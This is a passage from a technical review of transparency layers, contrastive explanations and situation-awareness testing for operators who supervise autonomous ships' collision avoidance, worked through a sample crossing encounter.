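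The display also needs the smallest distance between the ships along the whole planned track. The ordinary CPA ignores planned turns, so after the first turn it would read 1.8 miles whatever the system planned to do next. If the system planned to return to 000° after 12 minutes instead of 18, the ships would pass 1.0 mile apart. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a working interface partly modelled on these layers, calculates the distance along the predicted tracks of both ships.

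Van de Merwe, citing Endsley, notes that a plan is of limited use to an operator who cannot change it. In Jose and colleagues' interface, the supervisor either approves the manoeuvre or takes over. Other systems turn by themselves unless someone stops them. The planning layer should show which of these applies and a countdown to the turn, because an operator who expects the ship to wait for approval may otherwise still be reading when it turns. It is worse if the operator expects the ship to turn by itself when it is waiting for approval, because the ship then stays on its old course.

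### The analysis layer

The analysis layer shows the reasons for the system's decisions. In the drawings by van de Merwe and colleagues, the target on a collision course is red, and another target that the system took into account when planning the manoeuvre is orange. Short labels give the type of encounter and vessel, such as HO for head-on and MV for motor vessel. Tables beside the radar picture give more detail about each target and the factors used to choose a safe speed. An indicator around own ship shows where the ship can manoeuvre.

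In the crossing encounter, if the system's limit is a CPA of 1 mile, the target would be red and carry the labels "CR" for crossing and "MV". Its row in the table would read "bearing 045°, 6.0 miles, course 270°, 10 knots, TCPA 23 minutes, CPA 0.3 to 0.8 miles, limit 1.0", with the CPA as a range because the target's course is uncertain. A line below would add "crossing, target to starboard: own ship gives way". This is level 2 awareness, or comprehension. An operator who had mistaken own ship for the stand-on vessel could notice the mistake here.

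The manoeuvrability indicator needs some changes before it would help. In the drawings it looks one six-minute step ahead. At the start of the encounter the ships stay more than three miles apart for six minutes whichever way own ship turns, so every direction would look free. Zhang and colleagues describe a related design, a rosette of coloured sectors. If each sector's colour depended on the CPA that own ship would get by turning there now and holding that course, the ring would be based on these figures:

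| New course | CPA (miles) | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|
| 340° | 1.8 | ahead of the target |
| 350° | 1.2 | ahead |
| 000° | 0.5 | ahead |
| 010° | 0.1 | astern, barely |
| 020° | 0.7 | astern |
| 030° | 1.2 | astern |
| 040° | 1.8 | astern |

With a limit of 1 mile, the ring would be red from about 353° to 025°. An operator could see that a cautious 10° turn to starboard is worse than no turn, which is hard to work out from CPA and TCPA alone. The ring also needs a second colour for courses to port of the red sector. A turn to 340° gives as much room as one to 040°, but it takes own ship across the target's bow, which should be avoided under the crossing rule.

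### The detection layer

The detection layer shows what the system has detected and which sensors it used. Van de Merwe and colleagues mark every target, relevant or not, with a green circle, an identifier and its type, and add the status of the sensors to the tables. This layer supports level 1 awareness, or perception, of both the surroundings and the ship's own systems.

In the encounter, the display would mark the target with a green circle and a number, the letters R and A for radar and AIS, and the age of its last observation. The sensor table would list radar, AIS and GPS as working, the lidar as out of range, and the forward camera as not covering the target's bearing. An operator who wanted to see the target would know to use another camera.

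This layer comes last in the display, but it is the most likely to reveal that the system is wrong. In the earlier case, the ship's picture has the target at 10 knots instead of 12. The planning and analysis layers agree because both rely on the same false speed, and the sensor table looks normal because every sensor is working. If the false speed came from AIS, the operator could find the error by comparing "AIS 10 knots" with "radar 12 knots", so the layer should list the values from each source whenever they differ by more than the expected error.

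Researchers have not thoroughly tested the choice of what to show the operator. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked two navigators, with 5 and 19 years of experience, to describe aloud how they thought the system would solve each of five traffic situations. They used the answers to revise the display before the later experiment with 34 navigators. But none of the situations involved bad weather or a technical failure. Jose and colleagues likewise gave their system perfect data on the other vessels' positions. Both designs are therefore better developed for showing a working system's planned actions than for revealing faults.

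The operator should be able to see the ordered course next to the actual heading and rudder angle, because a rudder can jam or a command can get lost. Otherwise, an operator who sees a planned track to the north-east could easily assume that the turn has begun. Van de Merwe and colleagues don't give action control its own layer, on the grounds that the system only carries out the decision at that stage and processes no information. That is true of the software, but the operator still needs to see whether the ship has responded.

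### Chen's transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues developed another widely used scheme, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, for soldiers who work with robots. Its three levels are based on Endsley's. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes level 1 as the machine's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is.

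One of their examples is a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. At level 1, its display shows where the robot is, where it is going, what resources it has left and its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. Level 2 adds the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. Level 3 adds its predicted arrival time and resource use, and marks uncertain information with a blurred halo around the symbols.

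The two models sort the crossing encounter's display differently:

| Item on the display | Layer in van de Merwe's model | Level in Chen's model |
|---|---|---|
| Target at 045°, 6.0 miles | Detection | 1 |
| Turn to 040° | Planning | 1 |
| Crossing, own ship gives way | Analysis | 2 |
| Red sector from 353° to 025° | Analysis | 2 |
| CPA of 0.3 to 0.8 miles without a turn | Analysis | 3 |
| CPA of 1.8 miles with the planned turn | Planning | 3 |

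Chen's level 1 covers both what the machine perceives and what it plans, while van de Merwe's model places these at opposite ends of the process. Chen's model gives predictions a separate level, but van de Merwe's spreads them over the analysis and the plan. Uncertainty belongs to Chen's level 3 but has no fixed place among van de Merwe's layers. Chen's levels are independent, unlike Endsley's, so a designer could show a prediction without the reasoning.

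For collision avoidance, van de Merwe's division is the more useful starting point, because an operator who doubts a manoeuvre can trace it back to the analysis and then to the sensors to find where the error arose. Chen's model is a good checklist afterwards, because a designer who works only through van de Merwe's stages could easily leave out the system's confidence level or the manoeuvre's predicted result.

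The 2018 version of Chen's model adds communication from the person to the machine. Chen and colleagues give the example of a plan built around three constraints, where the operator knows that one is irrelevant and can tell the machine to ignore it. At sea, the operator may have agreed by radio with the master of a target ship that the target will turn. The collision avoidance system cannot take that agreement into account unless the operator can enter it through the display.

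### All at once or on request

The case for showing all the layers at once is that operators do not ask for information they have no reason to want. The officers on the Royal Majesty did not suspect a problem with their GPS receiver, so they probably would not have opened a menu to check it. A permanent display also keeps the same layout, so people learn where to find things on it.

However, every symbol takes up room on the screen. In a strait with 30 vessels, labelling each with a number, vessel type, encounter type and set of sensor letters puts 120 small labels on the screen, and perhaps four of them belong to the ship that matters. The labels can also cover a weak radar echo, which may be the only sign of a boat the system has missed. Van de Merwe lists this among the limits of transparency, that important information can get lost in the noise.

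Reading takes time too. If own ship waits for approval before it turns, two minutes of reading reduces the CPA from 1.8 to 1.6 miles, which is acceptable at a distance of 6 miles. After eight minutes, a turn to 040° gives a CPA of less than a mile. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, a survey paper on navigators' attitudes, Jirak and colleagues (2026) warn that explanations can add to the operator's load if they are badly timed, too technical or barely relevant to the task.

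Jose and colleagues give the supervisor some time to read the plan by looking ahead. Their program simulates the movement of all the ships in five-second steps and runs the planner again at each step, until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. The supervisor receives the plan before the ship reaches that point. The prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes, so the program stops at a time limit.

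They also conclude that future displays may work better if they give contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, on demand or only in certain situations. This approach is sensible for explanations but riskier for warnings. A reasonable compromise is to keep the planning layer always in view, add the analysis layer for any target within the system's limits, and let the operator open the rest of the detection layer when needed. A failed sensor or a disagreement between sources should appear automatically.

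### On the chart or on a separate screen

A planned track is of little use to the operator unless it is shown with the water it crosses. After 18 minutes on 040°, own ship would be 2.3 miles east of its original route, and the operator needs to see whether there is a shoal or another ship there. This is a strong reason to draw the plan on the electronic chart or radar screen that navigators already use. Zhang and colleagues also favour chart-centred displays.

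Numbers are easier to compare in a table than on the chart, and a table beside the chart doesn't hide anything on it. Both research groups split their displays this way. The display by Jose and colleagues has a map on the left, with the proposed track in white, an alternative in orange and the original route in faint red. The dots along the tracks are further apart when a ship is faster, so the operator can judge speed without reading a number. A column on the right shows courses and speeds, explanations and target data.

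The one real advantage of a completely separate screen is that it leaves the original radar picture untouched. If the transparency layers go on the radar screen, the operator should be able to remove them with a single key and see the bare echoes. Otherwise the layers showing the system's conclusions obscure the echoes needed to check them.

Remote operators also need a view of the sea. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, 11 of 32 participants wanted cameras with a 360° view so they wouldn't have to keep switching between angles. Sketches for an autonomous ferry at NTNU pair such a view with a map that combines radar, lidar and AIS. A panel lists the steps of the system's routine and emergency programmes and highlights the active one. The operator in the crossing encounter would need to match a ship 45° to the right in the picture with the red symbol on the map, which would be easier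 if both showed the same target number.

### One ship or a fleet

A remote operator supervising several ships needs to know which one to look at. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for one person to supervise up to six ships in quiet open water by spending about ten minutes of every hour on each. Each ship would then go unwatched for about 50 minutes at a time, and a crossing encounter could begin and end in that time. A rota alone is therefore not enough, and the fleet display also has to alert the operator to the ship that needs attention.

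The order in which a fleet display lists the ships affects safety. Distance is a poor guide because a vessel half a mile away may be moving off. TCPA is better but overstates the time left to act. In the encounter it is 23 minutes, yet own ship has only eight minutes in which a turn to 040° still gives a CPA of 1 mile. A display that ranked ships by the time left for a normal manoeuvre would put this one above another ship with a TCPA of 15 minutes and a turn already under way.

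*Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) describes a control centre designed for small ferries in Gothenburg. The left screen shows the whole fleet and which event has priority. The right screen shows the selected event, with the system's recommendation, communication and commands. Smaller screens follow individual ferries but accept no commands, which should make it harder to give an order to the wrong vessel. The design is still a proposal, because only two people from the ferry project have reviewed the prototype, though they found its overall logic understandable. The interface's commands, such as hold and stop, suit a small ferry better than a cargo ship at 12 knots.

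An operator who turns to a ship in trouble may know nothing about it. Thomas Porathe, a maritime display designer based in Norway, proposed a standard format called the Quickly Getting Into the Loop Display. Zhang and colleagues describe it as showing coloured alerts for whatever deviates from normal, next to a short list of ways to intervene. For the crossing encounter, it might show one red line, "crossing from starboard, no turn yet, 8 minutes left", and the choices "turn to 040°" and "take control". The full layers would be one step away. Using the same format for every ship lets the operator find the same facts in the same place each time.

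### Fixed or adapted to the operator

Zhang and colleagues propose a display that adapts to the person using it. Their framework combines the state of the ship's systems, the surroundings, and evidence about the operator, such as response times, signs of workload and earlier interventions. Software would choose among a general overview, the reasons for a decision, its uncertainty, alternative actions and instructions for an emergency takeover. A busy operator might receive only the planned turn and its closest point of approach, while someone with more time might get the full analysis.

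A display that adapts to the operator's state could suit both a quiet night and a crowded strait, but the software has to infer that state from ambiguous evidence. A slow response may mean that the operator is overloaded, bored or carefully checking the radar, and each would call for a different display. If the software guesses wrong, it could remove the item the operator was about to read. A changing display also makes it harder for the operator to know whether a warning is missing because all is well or because the software has hidden it.

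Adapting the display to the traffic and the equipment, which the system has to assess anyway, is safer than adapting it to estimates of the operator's workload. A closest point of approach (CPA) below the limit, a planned change of course or a disagreement between radar and AIS can each bring up the relevant part of a layer, always in the same place. Such rules only add information, and the operator can learn them. Workload estimates could still influence less important matters, such as whether a routine message waits until the operator has finished with another ship.

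## Explaining why the ship chose a manoeuvre

A line on the chart from own ship towards the north-east shows the operator that the ship will turn to 040°. It doesn't show why the software chose that turn over slowing down or keeping the same course and speed for another five minutes. In her later work, as summarised by Jose and colleagues, Mica Endsley distinguishes transparency, which shares what a system perceives and is doing, from explainability, which clarifies the objectives and reasoning behind its actions. A display can show a complete plan without explaining it. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a simulator study of such a display, in which navigators saw a suggested route on the chart and then discussed what further explanation they needed.

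Operators need to know the reason for a manoeuvre mainly so that they can disagree if it is wrong. An operator surprised by a turn has either missed something or noticed a software error, and the route line on the display alone doesn't show which.

A full account of the software's reasoning would take too long to read at sea. Research in the social sciences suggests that people rarely want one, and usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. A contrastive explanation answers that question by giving the reason the ship chose one manoeuvre over a named alternative. Jose and colleagues worked out how to produce such explanations from the numbers inside a collision avoidance system.

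### How the planner chooses

Their method works with a common type of planner, simulation-based model predictive control. The planner starts from the course and speed that the autopilot would follow, adds a fixed change to one or both, and simulates where own ship would go. In the crossing encounter, one candidate path might stay on 000° at 12 knots, another might turn 40° to starboard, and another might keep the course but slow to 6 knots. The planner also predicts how the other vessels will move, and gives each path a score:

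total cost = collision risk + COLREGs compliance + deviation from the planned course and speed + change from the last command

The real planner has seven costs, because it counts course and speed separately and splits the COLREGs cost in two. Staying on 000° has no deviation cost but a high risk cost, while the reverse is true of a large turn. Another cost discourages the ship from altering course back and forth. The planner picks the path with the lowest total cost, own ship follows it for five seconds, and the planner runs again.

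### From costs to a sentence

The explanation program compares the chosen path with two others. One is the original route. The other is an alternative of a particular kind, such as a turn to port or a lower speed, and the program takes the cheapest path of that kind. For each comparison it calculates the saving on every cost:

saving = cost of the other path − cost of the chosen path

The method keeps only the largest improvement and expresses it in terms a navigator uses. It reports lower collision risk as a closest point of approach (CPA), measured along the simulated paths, better COLREGs compliance as a rule number, and less deviation as a difference in course or speed. A template turns the result into a sentence.

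The costs below are invented to show the arithmetic, and leave out the change from the last command:

| Path | Risk | Rules | Deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen turn to 040° | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Original route | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Turn to port | 5 | 30 | 8 | 43 |

The chosen turn scores better than the original route by 38 on risk and 10 on rules, but worse by 8 on deviation. Risk shows the largest improvement, so the sentence (also invented) might read: "The turn to 040° passes the target at 1.8 miles; the original route passes it at 0.5 miles." This leaves out the crossing rule, although the original route would take own ship across the target's bow. It also leaves out that the turn puts own ship 2.3 miles off its route after 18 minutes. The second omission is built into the method, because the program considers only the criteria on which the chosen path does better, so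 the operator never sees the manoeuvre's disadvantages.

Compared with the turn to port, the turn to starboard has a penalty 3 lower for risk, 30 lower for rules and the same for deviation. The sentence becomes: "The turn to starboard follows Rule 15; a turn to port does not." Rule 15 is the crossing rule, which any officer would know. But some turns to port leave just as much room, since a turn to 340° also gives a CPA of 1.8 miles, so an operator would be wrong to conclude from the sentence that port is the dangerous side.

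Neither sentence shows how close the decision was. The port turn scored 43, against 10 for the chosen path. If it had scored only 2 on risk and 1 on rules, its total would have been 11, and the operator would have read the same words. The program can always give a reason, because a path with a lower total must score lower on at least one criterion, however small the difference between the totals.

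The stated reason also depends on how the designers weight each factor. If they weighted the rules four times as heavily, the original route would score 40 on rules, and the turn would lower the rules score by more than the risk score. The first sentence would then be about Rule 15 instead of distance, even though the ship would make the same turn in the same traffic. The first sentence therefore gives the factor that counted most in the software's calculation, which may not be what matters most to a seafarer.

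The choice of alternative also matters, because an operator who was thinking of slowing down learns nothing from a comparison with a port turn. If own ship dropped at once to 6 knots and stayed on 000°, the target would cross ahead and the CPA would be about 1.5 miles. The real figure would be lower, because a cargo ship would take several minutes to lose that much speed. Still, 1.5 miles is close enough to the chosen turn's 1.8 miles that the operator would want to know why the software rejected slowing down.

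### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched four recorded encounters on the interface, with the option to pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre or decline it and take over. The encounters were a head-on meeting, a crossing, two vessels approaching head-on, and two crossing vessels, one of which had to give way to own ship. The researchers chose the alternative manoeuvres by hand, and the software had the exact positions of the other vessels.

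All four officers accepted the manoeuvre in the first two trials, and three accepted it in the fourth. In the third trial, with two vessels head-on, three of the four declined. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose an alternative that broke one of the COLREGs. The remaining officer accepted, and one participant said the comparison had made accepting easier in that trial.

The third trial is the most informative because nothing suggests that the explanation was unclear. The officers had in mind a different solution that depended on a radio agreement, which the planner had no means of making. Their solution was not necessarily right. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. An agreed departure from the rules is safer than an unannounced one, but the target vessels in the recordings were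 programmed to hold their course regardless of any radio communication.

In the questionnaire, the officers rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to make a decision. Their answers about reacting quickly suggested extra workload. One officer had paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the drawn path was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

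Jose and colleagues warn that the favourable ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the display. A larger problem is that every trial included explanations, so the study cannot show whether they changed or improved anyone's decisions. The simulated ship was also an 8-metre boat, on which a poor decision is far easier to correct than on a cargo ship. For that reason, one officer thought comparisons would be more valuable on a large, slow-turning vessel, which is plausible but untested.

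### When the ship's picture is wrong

An explanation that accurately reflects the planner's costs inherits every error in the ship's picture of its surroundings. In the earlier case of the target making 12 knots instead of 10, a truthful explanation of why the software holds its course would be "Staying on 000° passes the target at 0.54 miles and keeps to the route," even though the ships then collide.

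In Jose and colleagues' design, the operator would not get even that sentence, because the program explains only departures from the autopilot's course or speed. For a supervisor, a wrong decision to do nothing is at least as dangerous as a wrong turn. The display should therefore also explain why the ship is keeping its course and speed whenever a target's CPA is small, say under a mile.

Including the assumption in the explanation would help, as in "0.54 miles, if the target keeps to 270° at 10 knots (AIS)." The operator then knows which figures to check against the radar. Specific explanations also make classification errors easier to spot. If a trawler with its nets out approaches from port and the software mistakes it for a cargo ship, anyone with a camera view can contradict the explanation "Rule 17, own ship stands on."

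A neat explanation may discourage the operator from checking the situation themselves. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, noticed a tendency toward passive decision-making when they added transparency layers to a display. The officers in Jose and colleagues' study could not have been misled, because the software's information was perfect. A better test would give some officers a faulty picture with explanations and others the same picture without them, and count how many in each group notice the fault.

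### Controllers that learn

A neural network, unlike a planner that adds up penalties, has no list of reasons for its choice. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program repeatedly tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. The trained network takes in positions and speeds and puts out a rudder angle, using millions of calculations that mean little to a person.

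Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built a controller whose internal values are easier to read. Their training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses the rudder angle and a critic that estimates the future reward of that choice. They split the critic's estimate into separate parts:

total value = value for reaching the waypoint + value for avoiding ship 1 + value for avoiding ship 2 + …

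A low value for one ship marks it as dangerous. Comparing each value with what it would be if the rudder stayed amidships shows the purpose of a turn. This amounts to a contrastive explanation with "go straight on" as the alternative. In one simulated run, a right turn after 600 seconds improved the values for avoiding ships. At 750 seconds, a left turn improved the value for the waypoint, although it slightly raised the danger.

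Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that the critic's values may not match the controller's real intention, because the critic only trains the actor and doesn't steer. They therefore also made the actor assign each ship a share of attention, which does affect the rudder. The shares always add up to one, so once own ship had avoided every collision, a harmless overtaking vessel received nearly all the attention. Multiplying attention by danger removed that false alarm.

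The two ways of reading the controller's intention agreed at around 600 seconds but showed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. During those five minutes, an operator could have received two different answers about which ship the controller was avoiding. Yoshioka and Hashimoto left expert evaluation to future work. Their training rewards also contain no term for the COLREGs, so an operator could learn from the controller which ship it was avoiding, but not which rule it was following.

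Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and train a simpler model to imitate it. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke et al., 2022) does this for a network that docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The simpler model is a decision tree that sorts situations into up to 312 groups by position, obstacles and speed, and uses a weighted sum in each group to predict the network's commands. The weights show how much each input contributed. For seafarers, the display condenses them into four bars: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading.

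On average, the best tree came within about 2% of the network's commands, measured against the full range of each control. Yet it failed a docking that the network completed, because small errors add up near a quay. The tree's explanations describe the tree rather than the network, and they are least reliable in close manoeuvring, when the operator most needs them. In some groups, the tree predicts a constant command and gives no explanation. The bars are also easy to misread. A long bar for velocity means that velocity mattered to the decision, even if the vessel is moving slowly. Gjærum and colleagues did not test the display on seafarers.

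For now this is a good argument for using cost-based planners in supervised ships. Their explanations use the same numbers the planner used to select the manoeuvre, so a designer can check that the stated reason is the real one. Zhang and colleagues also describe a method that uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees rather than sharp limits, instead of neural networks. It turns distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a confidence level. The advice is easy to understand, but a phrase like "slightly adjust" gives the operator less to check than a CPA does.

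### Asking the ship a question

Jose and colleagues suggest that a conversational system could let supervisors explore other manoeuvres in more depth. The operator in the crossing encounter could ask why the ship doesn't slow down. A sound design would pass that question to the planner, which would simulate the slower path and return the results. A language model would then put them into words, giving 1.5 miles at 6 knots against 1.8 miles for the turn. Without the planner, the model can still answer fluently, but it has to make up the reason.

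*Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets other ships and shore stations ask an autonomous ship about its status, decisions and intentions. In a ship simulator, the prototype gave coherent answers, but some were wrong because it had no connection to an autonomy system. The results showed less trust in it than in a human officer. Its flat speech and apparent inability to collaborate were also drawbacks.

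The three officers in Jose and colleagues' third trial wanted collaboration. In September 2025, SWZ Maritime (2025) reported the start of British trials, off Plymouth and Portsmouth, of Marine AI's language-model system, which would let uncrewed vessels talk to other ships. If such a system reached an agreement by radio, the planner would need that agreement as an input, and the operator would need to see it beside the plan.

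In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) have gone furthest in showing operators generated reasons during trials on the water. Their system sends a camera image to a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. The model picks a cautious short manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked for open water, and writes a brief reason for its choice. In five harbour runs past a buoy with a diving flag, operators in a control centre saw the choice and the reason before taking over with a joystick. One reason included the words "Diver operations—keep well clear and slow", information that a CPA calculation could not have provided.

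The answers took about 30 seconds. At the start of the crossing encounter, that delay would reduce the CPA by only 0.05 miles, but in a harbour it could be most of the time available. A good description of the scene also doesn't guarantee a good choice. In a separate test on 40 harbour scenes, a faster version picked a manoeuvre that people considered acceptable 68% of the time, compared with 50% for always keeping to starboard and 45% for staying put. It could have given equally confident reasons for the choices they considered unacceptable.

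Language models that read the chart as a picture add another source of error. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on more than 77,000 questions about nautical charts and found substantial weaknesses in recognising symbols and judging the relative positions of features. All ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the leading commercial models may do better. The models judged the importance of chart changes more accurately when given the relevant facts. This supports the role proposed in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026), where the language model summarises and explains data from the vehicle's other software but has no authority to control the vehicle.

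### What operators want from an explanation

Three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study wanted to choose which alternative manoeuvre to compare. One suggested that the system could offer a first comparison and let the supervisor replace it. The officers asked for alternatives with different CPAs and TCPAs, and one saw little use for comparisons with a lower speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. In Christensen and colleagues' runs, operators preferred short phrases to dense text. They wanted a constant indication of who was in control, and hazards marked in the camera view so that they didn't have to look back and forth to the map.

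A larger survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, asked seafarers and nautical students about a simulated assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. They judged still images of a simple encounter and a crowded one, first without help and then with the assistant's advice. The advice came with scores for how much rudder and speed had influenced the decision.

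Trust in the assistant was moderate and hardly differed between the two encounters. Most participants said the advice had not changed what they intended to do, but this is weak evidence against the explanations because the assistant was always right and the participants' own answers generally were too. Their ratings of the explanations reflected three separate factors, so a single satisfaction score could not show, for example, that an officer found an explanation clear but distracting.

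Participants said they hoped that the assistant would save time, support situation awareness and give young officers confidence. They worried about failed sensors, false GPS positions and sequences of encounters too complex for the software. Many of their objections were more about the officers than the technology. One participant feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Training could partly address these concerns by following the survey's procedure, in which the officer commits to a decision before seeing the software's choice and the reason for it.

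## Measuring whether the operator's picture is accurate

Studies of explanations have mostly asked officers whether the explanations helped. An officer can sincerely answer yes and still be mistaken about the traffic, so researchers also have to compare the operator's beliefs with the facts. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and counted 38 measurement tools. They recommend Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as current best practice. Researchers using it freeze a simulation, hide the displays and ask the operator questions with checkable answers.

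### Running a measurement

The researcher starts by choosing encounters in which an operator could go wrong. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues created sixteen traffic situations at two levels of complexity and tested 34 navigators on displays that showed four amounts of information. A good set for collision avoidance would include crossings in which own ship gives way and others in which it stands on. It also needs some encounters in which the ship's picture is wrong, because an operator who always believes the display will do well in all the others.

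The questions come from the task analysis, which lists what the operator needs to know for each decision. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* gives Endsley's requirements: a question should be relevant to the operator's awareness, clear, free of opinion and easy to mark right or wrong. "What colour is the target's hull?" has a definite answer but doesn't matter. "Is the situation safe?" matters but depends on opinion. For the crossing encounter, frozen after six minutes with own ship still on 000°, three suitable questions would be:

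| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perceiving | Where is the target? Mark it on this blank chart. | Bearing 047°, 4.4 miles |
| 2, understanding | Which ship must keep clear? | Own ship |
| 3, projecting | If neither ship changes course or speed, will own ship pass ahead, pass astern or collide? | Ahead, by about half a mile |

A supervisor should also have to predict the software, for example by answering "What will own ship do next, and when?"

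The researcher then sets the correct answers before anyone takes the test. Positions come from the simulator's log, with a stated tolerance, such as 10° in bearing and half a mile in distance. Answers about which vessel gives way come from the COLREGs, and a question is a poor one if several experienced navigators can't agree on its answer.

Moens and colleagues also summarise the published advice on when to freeze the run and ask questions. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the run. Later ones should follow at unpredictable intervals of three to six minutes, with at least two or three freezes per run. Each should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions, which allows 8 to 12 seconds per question. Operators need three to five practice runs first.

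The crossing encounter is too short for more than two freezes before the decision, because own ship has only eight minutes in which a turn to 040° still gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of 1 mile. Starting the simulation ten minutes earlier, with the target 8.6 miles away, would allow more.

Random timing prevents operators from preparing for a freeze, but it can miss the event of interest. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a study of people working alongside a robot, used preset points instead. One of its freezes concerned a remote-controlled car that suddenly came out from behind a table and crossed the person's path. A sensible compromise is to freeze at a random moment within a few minutes of the event.

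The simplest scoring method is to add up the correct answers. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used one question per level about each ground vehicle that a person supervised, five times in a trial, for a total out of 30. But a supervisor who missed only the projection questions would score 20, and someone who made occasional mistakes at every level could get the same score, though the two need different help. Moens and colleagues therefore advise against combining scores across levels or freezes. When Madsen and colleagues tested nautical students and licensed navigators with SAGAT, their transparency layers did not improve all three levels equally, which a single total could have hidden.

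The last step is to compare displays. If each navigator uses both, half should start with one and half with the other, and each navigator should face different encounters of similar difficulty on the two displays. The comparison also has to allow for guessing. Someone guessing among three possible answers will be right about a third of the time, so 40% correct is hardly better than chance.

### Two answer keys

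Suppose four vessels are near own ship, but the autonomous system tracks only three because it has missed a small boat. The researcher freezes the simulation and asks the operator how many vessels are nearby. An operator who answers "three" has correctly reported what the system is tracking but has missed a vessel that is actually there.

Whether this operator passes therefore depends on the answer key. If the researcher takes the answers from the system's own data, the operator gets full marks for repeating the system's mistake. A more persuasive display would then score better even if it made operators less likely to look for the fourth boat. But using only the true positions doesn't show whether the operator knows what the software will react to.

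The solution is to ask both "How many vessels are there?" and "How many is the system tracking?" and to score the answers separately:

| Vessels there / tracked | Right about the sea | Right about the ship's picture | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | No | Yes | The display is complete |
| 4 / 4 | Yes | No | The system knows about the boat |
| 4 / 3 | Yes | Yes | The system has missed a boat |

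An operator who answers "four" to both questions has seen the boat, perhaps on camera, but expects the ship to avoid it, and so may wait for the ship to turn when it will not. Only an operator who answers "four" to the first question and "three" to the second has a reason to take over.

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* used three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot at each freeze. A test for ship operators could use the same split, and the second group should cover what the system has detected and concluded as well as what the ship is doing.

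The two answer keys differ only when the ship's picture is wrong. In the earlier case of a target making 12 knots instead of 10, the answer to the projection question is "collide" according to the facts and "pass ahead" according to the ship's picture. At the six-minute freeze, the target's true and expected positions are so close that marking either would fall within the tolerance, so a test with only perception questions would miss the error.

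### Does freezing test memory or disturb the task?

SAGAT's critics object that blanking the screen turns a test of awareness into a test of memory. Operators don't normally have to memorise a CPA, because they can look it up in the table whenever they need it. An operator who can't recall "0.54" may still be supervising the ship well. Critics also point out that skilled people respond to cues they can't easily put into words, so their answers may understate what they know.

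Another objection is that freezing the simulation changes the situation awareness it is supposed to measure. The pause interrupts the operator's train of thought, and the questions hint at what to monitor. An operator who has just been asked which sensors are working is likely to check them after the restart.

Moens and colleagues report that Endsley's reviews of earlier experiments found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, and that none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any. Other reviews still call the method intrusive. Moens and colleagues think the reviewers mean different things by the word, because some looked at performance and others at awareness itself or at disruption of real work. They consider it unsettled whether freezing the simulation alters awareness. A researcher can look for signs that it does by comparing answers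 from the first freeze with those from later ones. If operators suddenly get better at the sensor questions, the test has probably taught them to pay attention to the sensors.

The case for SAGAT also rests on how often it detects a difference that researchers expected, such as one between a good display and a poor one. It did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. These figures are not fully conclusive, because a study counts as a failure of SAGAT when the expected difference didn't appear, even though the display may simply not have helped. Moens and colleagues add that the supporting evidence comes from reviews by SAGAT's inventor. They also cite a 2020 critique by Bakdash and colleagues, who warned that selecting results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance. However, the reviews cover more than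 200 studies by many researchers. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon also found support for freeze questions and raised doubts about ratings and interviews after a trial.

The objection that these questions test memory applies most strongly to questions about exact figures and much less to questions about understanding. An operator who has to look at the screen to find out which ship gives way has not understood the encounter. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking whether the target's bearing is nearly steady instead of asking for the bearing to the degree.

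### Questions while the simulation runs

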